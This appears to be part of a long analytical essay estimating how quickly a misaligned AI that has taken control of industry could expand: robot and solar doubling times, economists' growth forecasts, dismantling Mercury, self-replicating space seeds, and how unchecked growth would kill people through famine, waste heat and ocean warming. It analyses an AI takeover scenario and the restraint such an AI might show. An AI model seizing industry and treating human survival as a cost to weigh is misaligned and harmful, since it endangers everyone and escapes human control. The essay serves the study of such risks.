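In the next stage robots replace the workers, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its physical capital is worth, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years, or perhaps one if AI managed it better. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen that to one or two years, and cheap AI labour might then halve it. They settle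 on about a year, although they also write "a few years" in their appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

The pace should then pick up, because manufacturers learn as they produce. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times output must double before costs halve, and expect one to five doublings for robots. Halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which robots can make more robots. If output initially doubles in a year and costs halve every three doublings, the average for the whole economy, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The total stays under six years no matter how many doublings follow, so some physical limit must eventually stop the acceleration.

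Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. In the last stage they describe, nanotechnology, very small machines build larger things, because small objects can copy themselves faster than big ones. Bacteria double in hours but are too simple to serve as a model. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from this that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks.

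The analogy is weak because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start with ore and sunlight. Algae start with sunlight and minerals, and the fastest double in a few hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up a bridge or send power across a continent. But animals didn't evolve to build factories, so there is no reason to think they set the limit for machines. The energy payback calculation is better evidence that doubling in weeks is possible, at least for power, because it counts the materials and energy directly.

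### Bottlenecks, lags and economists' forecasts

Most economists expect much slower growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 leading economists typically predicted that the American economy would grow 2.5 percent a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the best-developed argument for slow growth.

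Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks. Even if machines perform all but one of them in unlimited quantities, the last task still limits total output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Growth stays modest as long as people perform some of them and improve at them only slowly. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

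Binder's method is, if anything, stricter about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti let firms partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of another. In Binder's input-output tables, every sector needs its materials in fixed proportions, so a shortage of any one stops production. Binder still gets rapid growth because machines can make every input, including the machines that replace workers. The disagreement is over whether some essential task would still need people.

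Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needed people, those freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before running short of workers. During that growth, a misaligned AI would still need human workers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that inventors would concentrate on whichever tasks were limiting production, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas help all tasks alike.

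Some weak links matter to a human economy but not to a misaligned AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking of AI work as the last bottleneck, the 1 percent that holds back the other 99. An AI that has taken control wouldn't need that checking, or babysitters, lawyers or singers. It would still need every component of a chip factory, and Binder's averages may hide how slow some of those components are to copy. A few rows in his tables cover all semiconductors and the equipment for making them, but the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company. Copying that company's suppliers could take much longer than copying an average factory.

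Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The survey suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When the economists considered a scenario in which robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people, they still forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with a range from 1 to 7 percent. Their reasons included ageing populations, trade wars and the decades that businesses took to adopt electricity. Few of these would slow down an AI that owned all the factories. The economists were also forecasting GDP, which can rise slowly while the quantity of machinery grows rapidly, because machinery gets cheaper as it becomes abundant.

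One of their reasons, that power plants and factories take years to build, does apply to an AI. Binder's estimate of 0.59 a year includes an average lag of six months before buildings are useful. In a version without equipment delays or extra mining costs, raising that lag from zero to two years cuts the growth rate substantially, from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, but the doubling time is still only about 17 months.

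Lags reduce growth far more when growth is fast. If machinery could grow at a rate of 4 a year with new machines working at once, a six-month lag would cut that rate to 1.7, and doubling the machines' efficiency would raise it only to 2.4. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone has built a large plant. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 4,096-fold in that time. Its plants would have to be running within days or weeks of the first steel delivery, so they would have to be small, standardised units, which nobody has yet designed in detail.

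Vasco Grilo's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) makes a more general criticism, that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That gap is serious for predicting the human economy but smaller here, because the argument about sparing Earth already assumes an AI that controls industry and wants it to grow. On that assumption, the yearly doubling looks fairly solid, and doubling every four to eight months looks plausible. A doubling time of two weeks is a physical limit for one sector, and an AI would reach it only by redesigning nearly everything else as well.

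### From 18 terawatts to 6 petawatts

Suppose an AI starts with 18 terawatts, slightly less than people use now, and expands until solar film covers all the world's land and yields 6 petawatts. That is 333 times as much power, or about 8.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | What it corresponds to | Time to reach 6 petawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | Today's methods, solar power, with lags | 15 years |
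| 14 months | Today's methods, with lags | 10 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's starting speed | 8.4 years |
| 8 months | Known methods, slow end | 5.6 years |
| 4 months | Known methods, fast end | 2.8 years |
| 2 weeks | Near the limit for solar power | 4 months |

These times assume a constant rate. With Binder's slow start, the first two doublings take 6.6 years and the rest take 14 months each, for a total of about 14 years. If growth instead starts at one doubling a year and speeds up with experience, with costs halving every three doublings, the total is about five years.

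In the four-month case, the last doubling would take a fortnight, and the AI would have to roll out 75 million square kilometres of film in that time, enough to cover half the world's land. If the film contained as much copper as the present design does, the AI would also need 2.6 billion tonnes of copper, more than today's mines would produce in a century. Growth would probably slow before then.

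An AI that already had machines able to double every two weeks could start with 18 gigawatts, a thousandth of the world's present energy supply, without first converting the existing economy. It could pass 18 terawatts after ten doublings, or 20 weeks, and reach 6 petawatts about 17 weeks later. If it first had to spend a year learning to build such machines, that year would be longer than the whole period of growth.

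## When would industry in space overtake industry on Earth?

The early phase ends when an AI's industry in space outgrows its industry on Earth. Suppose an AI lands a 100-tonne seed, the first package of self-replicating industry sent from Earth to another body. If industry in space doubled every month, it would pass the largest industry Earth could support in a little over two and a half years. If it doubled every year, that would take more than thirty years. Neither figure includes the time needed to develop a working seed, which could be the longest part and which almost nobody has tried to estimate.

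### Taking Mercury apart

Many estimates of growth in space go back to *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. The probes needed a great deal of energy, so Armstrong and Sandberg planned a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. The plan appears in the March 2013 preprint, but the journal version cuts nearly all of it.

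Mercury suits the purpose because sunlight there is more than six times as strong as at Earth and about 70 percent of the planet is metal. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is ample for mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines.

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. About 9 kilowatts of sunlight fall on each square metre, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of it ends up as usable power, so the panels supply about 3 GW. A tenth of this power runs electromagnetic launchers that throw material off the planet. The rest goes to breaking up and refining rock, and to losses. Lifting a kilogram to escape velocity takes about 9 megajoules, so the launchers can throw 33 kilograms a second. If half of that mass becomes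 collectors, it makes about 4 square metres of them a second, and the first array lifts enough material for another square kilometre in less than three days.

The slow part is turning the material into collectors and moving them into the right orbits. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for this, so the power supply doesn't grow at all for the first five years. Over the next five, new collectors arrive at a steady rate until there are nearly 700 square kilometres of them. Those collectors power more launchers, and growth gradually becomes smooth and exponential. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who might come to control the solar system, rebuilds the model and finds that 99 percent of the material leaves in those four years. The last collectors reach their orbits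 around year 36.

Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm in 36 years takes about 55 doublings, or one roughly every eight months. Growth can be that fast despite the five-year lag because each square kilometre of collectors lifts material for hundreds more while the first batch is still in the factory. The lag is easy to mistake for the doubling time, and the essay's author does so in a reply to a reader. At five years per doubling, the same growth would take 275 years.

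The lag still controls the pace. Let A be the area of the collectors, τ the lag, and k the number of square kilometres of new collectors for which one existing square kilometre can lift the material in a year, which is about 135 on the assumptions above. Then

dA/dt = k · A(t − τ)

and the growth rate g settles at the value that satisfies g = k · e^(−gτ). With a five-year lag, g is about 1 a year. The table solves the same equation for shorter lags.

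| Lag between mining and working collector | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 to 9 months | 36 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | under 2 years |

This simplified version gives 36 years where Armstrong and Sandberg get 31, so the times in the other rows are probably a little too long as well. Cutting the lag to a tenth makes the whole job only about six times faster, because the time spent gathering energy matters more when the lag is short.

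The lower rows assume more than quick factories, though, because the model includes the energy to run refineries and launchers but not the energy to build them. On Earth, the energy used to build new factories lengthens the doubling time of even the fastest solar power system, and it would do the same on Mercury. The omission matters for a one-month lag, though it makes little difference for a five-year one.

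Under the plan, industry in space would overtake industry on Earth roughly halfway through the timetable, after about 15 to 17 years and 21 doublings. By then the AI would have two million square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, enough to match 6 petawatts, the ceiling for solar power on all of Earth's land. It would have used less than a ten-billionth of Mercury, so most of the planet is irrelevant to the dispute about sparing Earth.

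### How much a bigger start is worth

In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a reader estimated that a colony of a billion kilograms, doubling every month, could take Mercury apart in about four years. The arithmetic is right, since Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, which is 48 doublings from a billion. The reader acknowledged leaving out heat, and the monthly doubling is an assumption. With a doubling every eight months, the same job would take 32 years.

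An AI could also start with a much smaller seed than a billion kilograms, which is a million tonnes, or about 300 times everything that rockets carried into orbit in 2025. A seed of 100 tonnes is ten thousand times smaller, but it would add only about 13 doublings, or 13 months at the commenter's speed of one doubling a month.

This weakens the reply that an AI starts out on Earth, because the AI only has to send a seed of industry that can grow in space, rather than move Earth's industry there. The size of Earth's industry then matters mainly because it affects how large a seed the AI can send, and a larger seed gives the AI a head start of a fixed number of doublings.

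Suppose one AI lands a seed of 100 tonnes and another lands one of 100,000 tonnes. The larger seed is a thousand times as big, so the AI with the smaller seed reaches any given size about ten doublings later. The table shows how long each would take to reach 6 petawatts if every 100 tonnes of seed came with 2 megawatts of solar panels and the seed needed no further supplies.

| Doubling time in space | 100-tonne seed | 100,000-tonne seed | Head start |
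|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years |
| 8 months | 21 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 4 months | 10 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 10 months |
| 2 weeks | 14 months | 10 months | 5 months |

The rebuilt Mercury model gives a similar trade-off between size and time. A project that starts four years after a rival has to begin about 80 times larger to catch up, and one that starts five years after the rival has to begin about 150 times larger.

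If each doubling takes a year, ten doublings take a decade. An AI that wanted to leave quickly would then have good reason to use Earth heavily, because a large industry can build and launch a large seed. The reply is therefore strongest if growth in space is slow. Growth there might well be slower than on Earth, at least at first, because a seed has no suppliers nearby and nobody has run a mine or a smelter on another body.

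If industry doubled at the same rate on Earth and in space, a seed in space would never catch up while Earth was still growing. Earth reaches its ceiling after 8.4 doublings, and by then a 100-tonne seed that landed at the start would produce less than a gigawatt. It would need 23 more doublings to match Earth. Earth, no longer growing, could contribute to those only by sending more equipment.

### Building a seed that needs nothing from Earth

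All these figures assume full closure, which means that a seed can copy every part of itself. No existing machine comes close to this. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a 1980 NASA study that sketched a 100-tonne lunar factory able to build a duplicate of itself in a year. But according to *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), that factory, like later lunar schemes, would have needed remote operators at first and periodic supplies from Earth.

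Exponential growth makes even a small need for supplies from Earth a serious problem. If a 100-tonne factory copied itself and a fifth of the mass of every copy had to come from Earth, the first copy would need 20 tonnes of imports. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the imports would total about 20,000 tonnes, more than six times what the world launched in 2025. After twenty doublings they would total 21 million tonnes. Cutting the imported share from 20 percent to 1 percent would delay the problem by only four or five doublings. An industry like this can become large, but it stays dependent on Earth, so a misaligned AI that relied on it would have to keep Earth's factories running and its launch sites supplied.

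The hardest parts to make in space are computer chips, because the machines that print them are heavy and intricate. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose a way around this. They would start on the Moon with equipment that can't copy itself and use it to build a cruder second generation, roughly at the level of 1700s technology. Later generations would advance from there to modern industry. Earth would at first send whole machines, then only boxes of electronics, then only chips. By the fifth generation, industry on the Moon would make its own chips.

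Metzger and colleagues estimate that building up industry on the Moon would take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment. The Moon would end up with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed and faster manufacturing, it could have as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology. They also expect that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The answer depends almost entirely on whether that is right, and they support it mainly with the general trend in robotics.

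Other designs differ widely in how big a seed they require. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* proposes sending only a modest package of materials to an asteroid and building the rest there, including the robots' frames. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) judges a fully robotic, independent factory to be beyond current technology and proposes one supervised by astronauts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator for their intergalactic probes, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak. Their upper bound is a 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly.

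The length of the early phase depends far more on the copying time than on the weight. Going from 12 tonnes to a million tonnes takes only about 16 doublings, while a copying time of 500 years is 6,000 times as long as one of a month.

An AI would have one advantage over these designers because it could run a copy of itself at the site, so it would need neither astronauts nor a radio link to operators on Earth. It would still need chips to run that copy, and more of them with every doubling.

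### Launch capacity

Forethought puts Starship's payload at 150 to 200 tonnes, so a single flight could lift a 100-tonne seed into low orbit. Sending the seed on to the Moon or Mercury would take several more flights to bring fuel. Rockets are therefore not much of an obstacle to a small seed with full closure, even though SpaceX had flown Starship only 11 times by early 2026 and had not yet reused its upper stage.

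Launch capacity limits large seeds. A million-tonne seed would need almost 6,700 flights, at 150 tonnes each, just to reach low orbit. SpaceX launched 165 orbital rockets in 2025, a record for the company. At that pace, the launches would take 40 years even if every rocket were a Starship. According to Fortune (2026), Musk has talked of 10,000 launches a year from a fleet of 20 to 30 Starships, a rate that would cut the time to eight months.

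The same shortage affects any seed that depends on imported parts. If rockets can't deliver those parts fast enough, growth in space slows to the rate at which Earth can add rockets. Earth then remains the AI's real industrial base for as long as the seed needs imports, however much machinery there is on the Moon.

### Heat

Toward the end of the Mercury plan, a large share of the Sun's output would reach one small planet, and nearly all of it would turn into heat. A body can shed heat into space only by radiating it, at a rate that rises with its surface area and with the fourth power of its temperature. The Quantum Milkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that Mercury would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the Sun's whole output, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin.

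If the launchers could work at 4,000 kelvin, and as much energy went into lifting as into heat, removing the planet would take about 50 years. At 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium, it would take about 13,000. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, which would make both times longer. The objection is sound, and building a full swarm from Mercury in 31 years looks impossible without some way around it.

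The Quantum Milkman considers several ideas, from floating tungsten barges on lava to smashing the dwarf planet Ceres into Mercury, and doubts most of them. The more promising ones are to make the collectors far lighter, so that much less of the planet has to be moved, and to mine asteroids, which cool more easily because they are spread out. The two would have to be combined, because the whole asteroid belt has less than one percent of Mercury's mass.

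Heat would prolong Earth's time as the main base only if it stopped growth in space before 6 petawatts, the ceiling for industry on Earth, and on Mercury it probably wouldn't. At 1,000 kelvin, Mercury can radiate about 4,000 petawatts, some 700 times Earth's ceiling. At 500 kelvin, it can radiate roughly 265 petawatts. About 170 of those are already taken up by heat from sunlight, which leaves room for an industry more than ten times Earth's ceiling. Industry on Mercury would reach its heat limit about two decades into the plan, several years after space had overtaken Earth. Industry on a small asteroid would reach its limit sooner, so an AI that avoided Mercury would have to spread its industry over many bodies, with more travel between them.

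### The time needed to invent it

Everything so far concerns growth after a seed exists. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, points out that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Forecasts that a Dyson swarm will follow a year or two after automated AI research usually leave out that difficulty. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. The only public example it could find was Binder's work on solar power.

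Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is exploratory engineering, a method for working out whether known physics allows a machine, not when anyone will have one. Epoch AI's essay defends the method with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who correctly showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, so the example also shows that a working machine can come decades after a correct calculation.

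A superintelligence would surely shorten that wait, but it's hard to say by how much, because some of the work consists of tests that thinking can't speed up. The only conclusive test of a factory designed to copy itself in a year is to let it try, which takes a year. If the copy lacks a valve or sensor, the next attempt takes another year. Simulation and tests of single parts would reduce the number of attempts needed, and an AI could run many attempts at once, but each full attempt would still take at least as long as the copying time.

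One critic of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* compared today's research on using materials found in space to a medieval blacksmith, and a self-replicating factory in deep space to a modern gigafactory. The critic thought that closing the gap quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme. The essay's estimate for a full swarm is 20 to 60 years. When asked for the reasoning, its author described the range as a subjective opinion based on an unpublished model.

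If development took ten years, it would last longer than all the growth that followed at a monthly doubling time. Earth would be the only base throughout, and industry there, doubling every year, would reach its ceiling before the first seed left. But some parts of Earth would still be more valuable to the AI than others. For example, another million square kilometres of solar film in Siberia wouldn't make a test on the Moon finish sooner.

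### Why an AI would grow before it launched probes

Even for an AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies, launching probes from Earth before there was industry in space would be a poor plan because of the energy required.

Armstrong and Sandberg count about four billion galaxies within reach of probes that leave at 99 percent of the speed of light. They would send 40 probes to each, because collisions with dust would destroy most of them. In the version that needs the least energy, every probe weighs one kilogram and has no rocket to slow it down. The expansion of space slows it instead, which works only for very distant targets. These launches take 9 × 10²⁸ joules. A full Dyson swarm could supply that in 24 minutes, even with two-thirds of the sunlight lost in the collectors and half of the remaining energy lost in the launchers. The version that needs the most energy uses heavier probes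 with fusion rockets, which travel at 80 percent of the speed of light and reach fewer galaxies. The swarm would take six hours to supply the energy for those launches.

With 6 petawatts, the version that needs the least energy would take about 480,000 years, or nearly a million if the launchers wasted half the energy. With the power people use today, it would take about 150 million years. An AI at Earth's power ceiling could launch a one-kilogram probe every three minutes if it used all its power for launches. In a year it would launch enough probes for about 4,300 galaxies, or one in a million of those within reach.

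The launches would end much sooner if the AI first put the same power into growth. Each doubling of the power supply halves the time the launches take, so the AI would finish soonest by growing until they would take about one and a half doubling times. With a doubling time of eight months, it would reach that point at about 6 × 10²¹ watts, a million times Earth's ceiling, after another 20 doublings, or a little over 13 years. The launches would then take about a year. If the power supply doubled every month, the growth would take just under two years and the launches about six weeks.

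In the version that needs the least energy, a ten-thousandth of a complete swarm could send every probe in five and a half months. Mercury could supply the material for a swarm of that size in 2 to 20 years with its surface at 1,000 kelvin, depending on how much of the energy sent there became heat. The heat limit that rules out building a full swarm in 31 years would therefore delay the probes by years or decades rather than millennia.

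## What would an AI have to hold back from for people to survive?

Industry that grew on Earth without limits would kill most people as a by-product, mainly through hunger and heat, long before it used enough power to boil the oceans. To prevent this, an AI could keep Earth's surface livable, move people into shelters and use the surface for industry, or scan people's brains and keep only the scans. Keeping only scans would restrict the AI least, though many people would consider that death.

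Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrialisation is a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm, and a much more important one. The climate could fail early in the expansion, well before the late stage at which a swarm would darken Earth.

### Hunger, smoke and carbon dioxide

If an AI relied on solar power, people would probably starve before the heat killed them. Fields suit solar film because they are flat, open and close to roads. If the area of film doubled every year, it would go from covering half the world's land to all of it in one year, while the world's grain stocks would last three or four months. An AI could also cause a famine by diverting natural gas to power stations. Nearly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, and the factories that make it run mostly on natural gas.

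Burning fossil fuels would do damage more slowly. Burning all of them would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon and raise carbon dioxide from 425 parts per million to about 2,000, according to *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026). The world would warm by 4 to 10 degrees Celsius. People now release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so an industry that started at that rate and doubled its fuel use every year would burn the whole stock in about nine years. Clearing the world's vegetation to make room for solar film could add 450 billion tonnes of carbon.

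Some of the pollution would be easy to prevent. Smelting a tonne of copper from common sulphide ore gives off about two tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and crops. Smelting the 88 million tonnes of copper in a 100-terawatt solar system would therefore produce more than twice as much sulphur dioxide as the whole world now emits in a year. Smelters can capture the gas, and many already do because they can sell the acid they make from it. An AI indifferent to people would capture it only if it had a use for the acid or needed to protect its machines from corrosion.

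### How much heat Earth can lose

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat, which Earth, like Mercury, can lose only by radiating it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. One petawatt of waste heat, about fifty times present energy use, would come to 2 watts per square metre, roughly half of the 4 or so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap.

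Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from a simple balance between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. With Earth's values filled in, their formula is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming in degrees, Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvin, and 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs per square metre. A petawatt then warms the planet by 0.6 degrees. But the formula leaves the atmosphere unchanged, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3 degrees of warming, a petawatt of waste heat should cause about 1.5.

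Water vapour also limits how much heat Earth can lose. A warmer surface normally radiates more, which restores the balance. In a very humid atmosphere, though, the radiation that reaches space comes from high, cool layers, and warming the surface only adds vapour underneath them. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that once the planet gains more energy than those layers can radiate, the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 kelvin and radiates at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. Heat generated on the planet counts toward this limit just as sunlight does. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) applies the same reasoning to planets that tides heat from within.

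*Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu, 2026) puts the limit at about 295 watts per square metre. Earth now absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, but a hot, humid atmosphere absorbs more. In the paper's model, the runaway begins when sunlight is 7 percent stronger than today, which implies that an atmosphere that hot and humid would absorb about 275 watts per square metre from the present Sun. That leaves room for only 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 10 petawatts across the whole Earth, compared with 56 watts, or 29 petawatts, if absorption stayed at today's level.

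| Effect | Warming | Heat needed if the atmosphere stayed the same | Heat needed with more water vapour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of biodiversity | 6 °C | 10 PW | about 4 PW |
| Large areas too hot for mammals, including people | 12 °C | 22 PW | about 8 PW |
| Runaway greenhouse | 37 °C | 75 PW | about 10 PW |

The first two thresholds are Balbi and Lingam's. The last column is rough because it applies a rule for small warmings to large ones and uses a model of the atmosphere as a single damp column. The dry air over real deserts lets more heat out, which raises the limit, and bright clouds could raise it further. People would be in danger well before the runaway. Naudé notes that six hours of exposure to a wet-bulb temperature of 35 degrees, at which sweating no longer cools the body, is fatal.

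The seas would delay the warming. Heating their top 100 metres by one degree takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules, which is half a year of heat at 10 petawatts. An AI whose industry doubled every year could therefore pass the limit and keep growing for a year or two before the sea surface became dangerously hot, although the land would warm faster. People could still be alive after the AI had built enough machinery for its heat to kill them.

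How soon an AI reached the limit would depend on its power source. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and a plant that drives steam turbines gives off about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, including the heat from using the electricity. Power beamed from space also adds energy to Earth. A solar panel collects light that was already arriving, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

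Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels add more, because they absorb several watts for each one they deliver. The estimates below are for film that reflects a tenth of the light and delivers 40 watts per square metre at a site that receives 200.

| Power source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Solar film floating on the sea, which is darker than the film | none |
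| Solar film on dark ground that reflects 15 percent of sunlight | 0.25 W |
| Microwaves beamed from space | about 1.2 W |
| Solar film on bright desert that reflects 35 percent | 1.25 W |
| Fission or fusion with steam turbines | about 3 W |

Ground solar therefore adds much less heat than nuclear power wherever it is built, but in bright deserts it adds no less than beamed power. This complicates sparing farms by putting the panels in deserts. Known copper could support 1.7 petawatts of ground solar, which would add about 2 petawatts of heat if all the panels lay on bright sand, roughly as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

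Heat probably wouldn't stop an indifferent AI from covering all the land with solar film and generating 6 petawatts. If the film reflected ten percentage points less light than the ground beneath it, it would add about 3 petawatts of heat, which most machines could tolerate. Generating the same power from fission would add 18 petawatts of heat, well past the runaway limit.

### Boiling the oceans

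Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that an AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers. That would take far more heat.

The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, calculate that warming that water by 100 degrees takes 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules. Turning it into steam takes much more energy, about 2.5 million joules per kilogram according to Zahnle, Lupu and colleagues (2020), in *Creation and Evolution of Impact-generated Reduced Atmospheres of Early Earth*. Heating and vaporizing the oceans therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁷ joules in total. Studies of asteroid impacts give similar figures, from 3.3 × 10²⁷ in *Risks for Life on Proxima b from Sterilizing Impacts* (2020) to 5 × 10²⁷ in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (2022).

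All the sunlight that reaches Earth would take some 700 years to deliver enough energy to boil the oceans. Doing so in one year would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ watts, some 20,000 times what solar film on all the land could supply.

The oceans would boil away slowly even after an AI passed the runaway limit. In Haqq-Misra and colleagues' model, the runaway begins when only 1.4 metres of water has evaporated, and some liquid remains until the surface reaches 374 degrees Celsius. An AI that produced 20 petawatts of heat, twice the limit, would need about 13,000 years to evaporate the rest.

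Naudé gets a much shorter time by assuming that a superintelligence makes the economy grow by 35 percent a year, with energy use growing nearly as fast. The surface then reaches 100 degrees after about 26 years. The calculation rounds 31.5 percent up to 35, and without that slip the answer is 30 years. At 100 degrees the oceans would still be mostly liquid, because the weight of the steam above them raises their boiling point. On the same assumptions, waste heat would pass 10 petawatts, the more immediate danger, after about 20 years.

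Few power sources could boil the oceans. All the world's fossil fuels hold only a few hundred-thousandths of the energy needed or less, and all the uranium dissolved in the sea would supply less than a tenth. Solar collectors in space could do it, but an AI with 10²⁰ watts there would be long past the early phase and would hardly need Earth for computing.

Fusion is the most plausible source of enough energy to boil the oceans. Planet Forward's *Is There a Practical Form of Nuclear Fusion?* estimates that the sea holds 4.6 × 10¹³ tonnes of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and that each tonne could release 2.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. The total is about 10³¹ joules, nearly 3,000 times the energy needed. Cococubed gives a lower yield for the simplest deuterium reaction, but that would still be enough to boil the oceans a thousand times over.

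An AI in a hurry could use the oceans to cool its fusion reactors, because water can absorb heat much faster than Earth can radiate it. If fusion power doubled every year, it could double about 13 times beyond the 10-petawatt limit before the oceans had all turned to steam. By then the AI would have nearly 10²⁰ watts of fusion power on Earth. Even at a kilowatt of heat per kilogram, far better than any present power station, the reactors would weigh about a thousand times as much as all the iron in known reserves. An industry able to build them could surely have built collectors in space as well.

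Boiling the oceans could absorb the reactors' heat only once, because the heat still has to leave the planet. Zahnle and colleagues estimate that an early Earth wrapped in steam would lose about 150 watts per square metre more than it absorbed from the Sun, if bright clouds reflected half the sunlight. At that rate, the oceans would take about 1,600 years to rain back. To radiate the reactors' 10²⁰ watts as they produced it, the planet would have to glow at more than 1,300 kelvin. Throwing the steam into space would take about 63 million joules per kilogram, over twenty times the energy needed to boil it. Even at 1,000 kelvin, a typical steam molecule moves at only about a tenth of escape velocity.

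For an early AI, cold seawater is a better coolant than boiling seawater. If the AI ran 6 petawatts of machinery and spread the heat evenly through the oceans, they would warm by one degree in about 30 years. It would need pumps to reach the deep water, but it would not need to boil any seawater in the few years before its industry in space took over.

### Three forms of restraint

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people by how much an AI would have to give up. It would give up the most by preserving Earth, less by keeping people in shelters, and the least by keeping them only as uploads (brain scans that a computer can run). The notes don't include the physical requirements for each. The estimates below are for all 8.2 billion people.

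| | Livable surface | Shelters | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for people | about 4 TW at subsistence | 8 to 40 TW | almost none in storage; 0.2 TW or more if the scans run |
| Land | at least 5 percent, with clean water and air | about 41,000 km² | a few warehouses |
| Building work | filters, carbon capture and perhaps sunshades | about 400 billion tonnes of buildings | equipment to preserve and scan every brain |
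| What the AI can still do | use deserts, seas and mines, within a heat limit | cover the land, foul the air and overheat the surface | anything, including taking Earth apart |

Keeping the surface livable mainly restricts how the AI makes its power. If it accepted another 1.5 degrees of warming, it could add about a petawatt of heat. That would allow 0.3 petawatts of electricity from fission, 0.8 from solar film on bright desert, or several petawatts from film on dark ground and at sea. Film at sea would need gaps, because covering large areas would starve the plankton that fish depend on.

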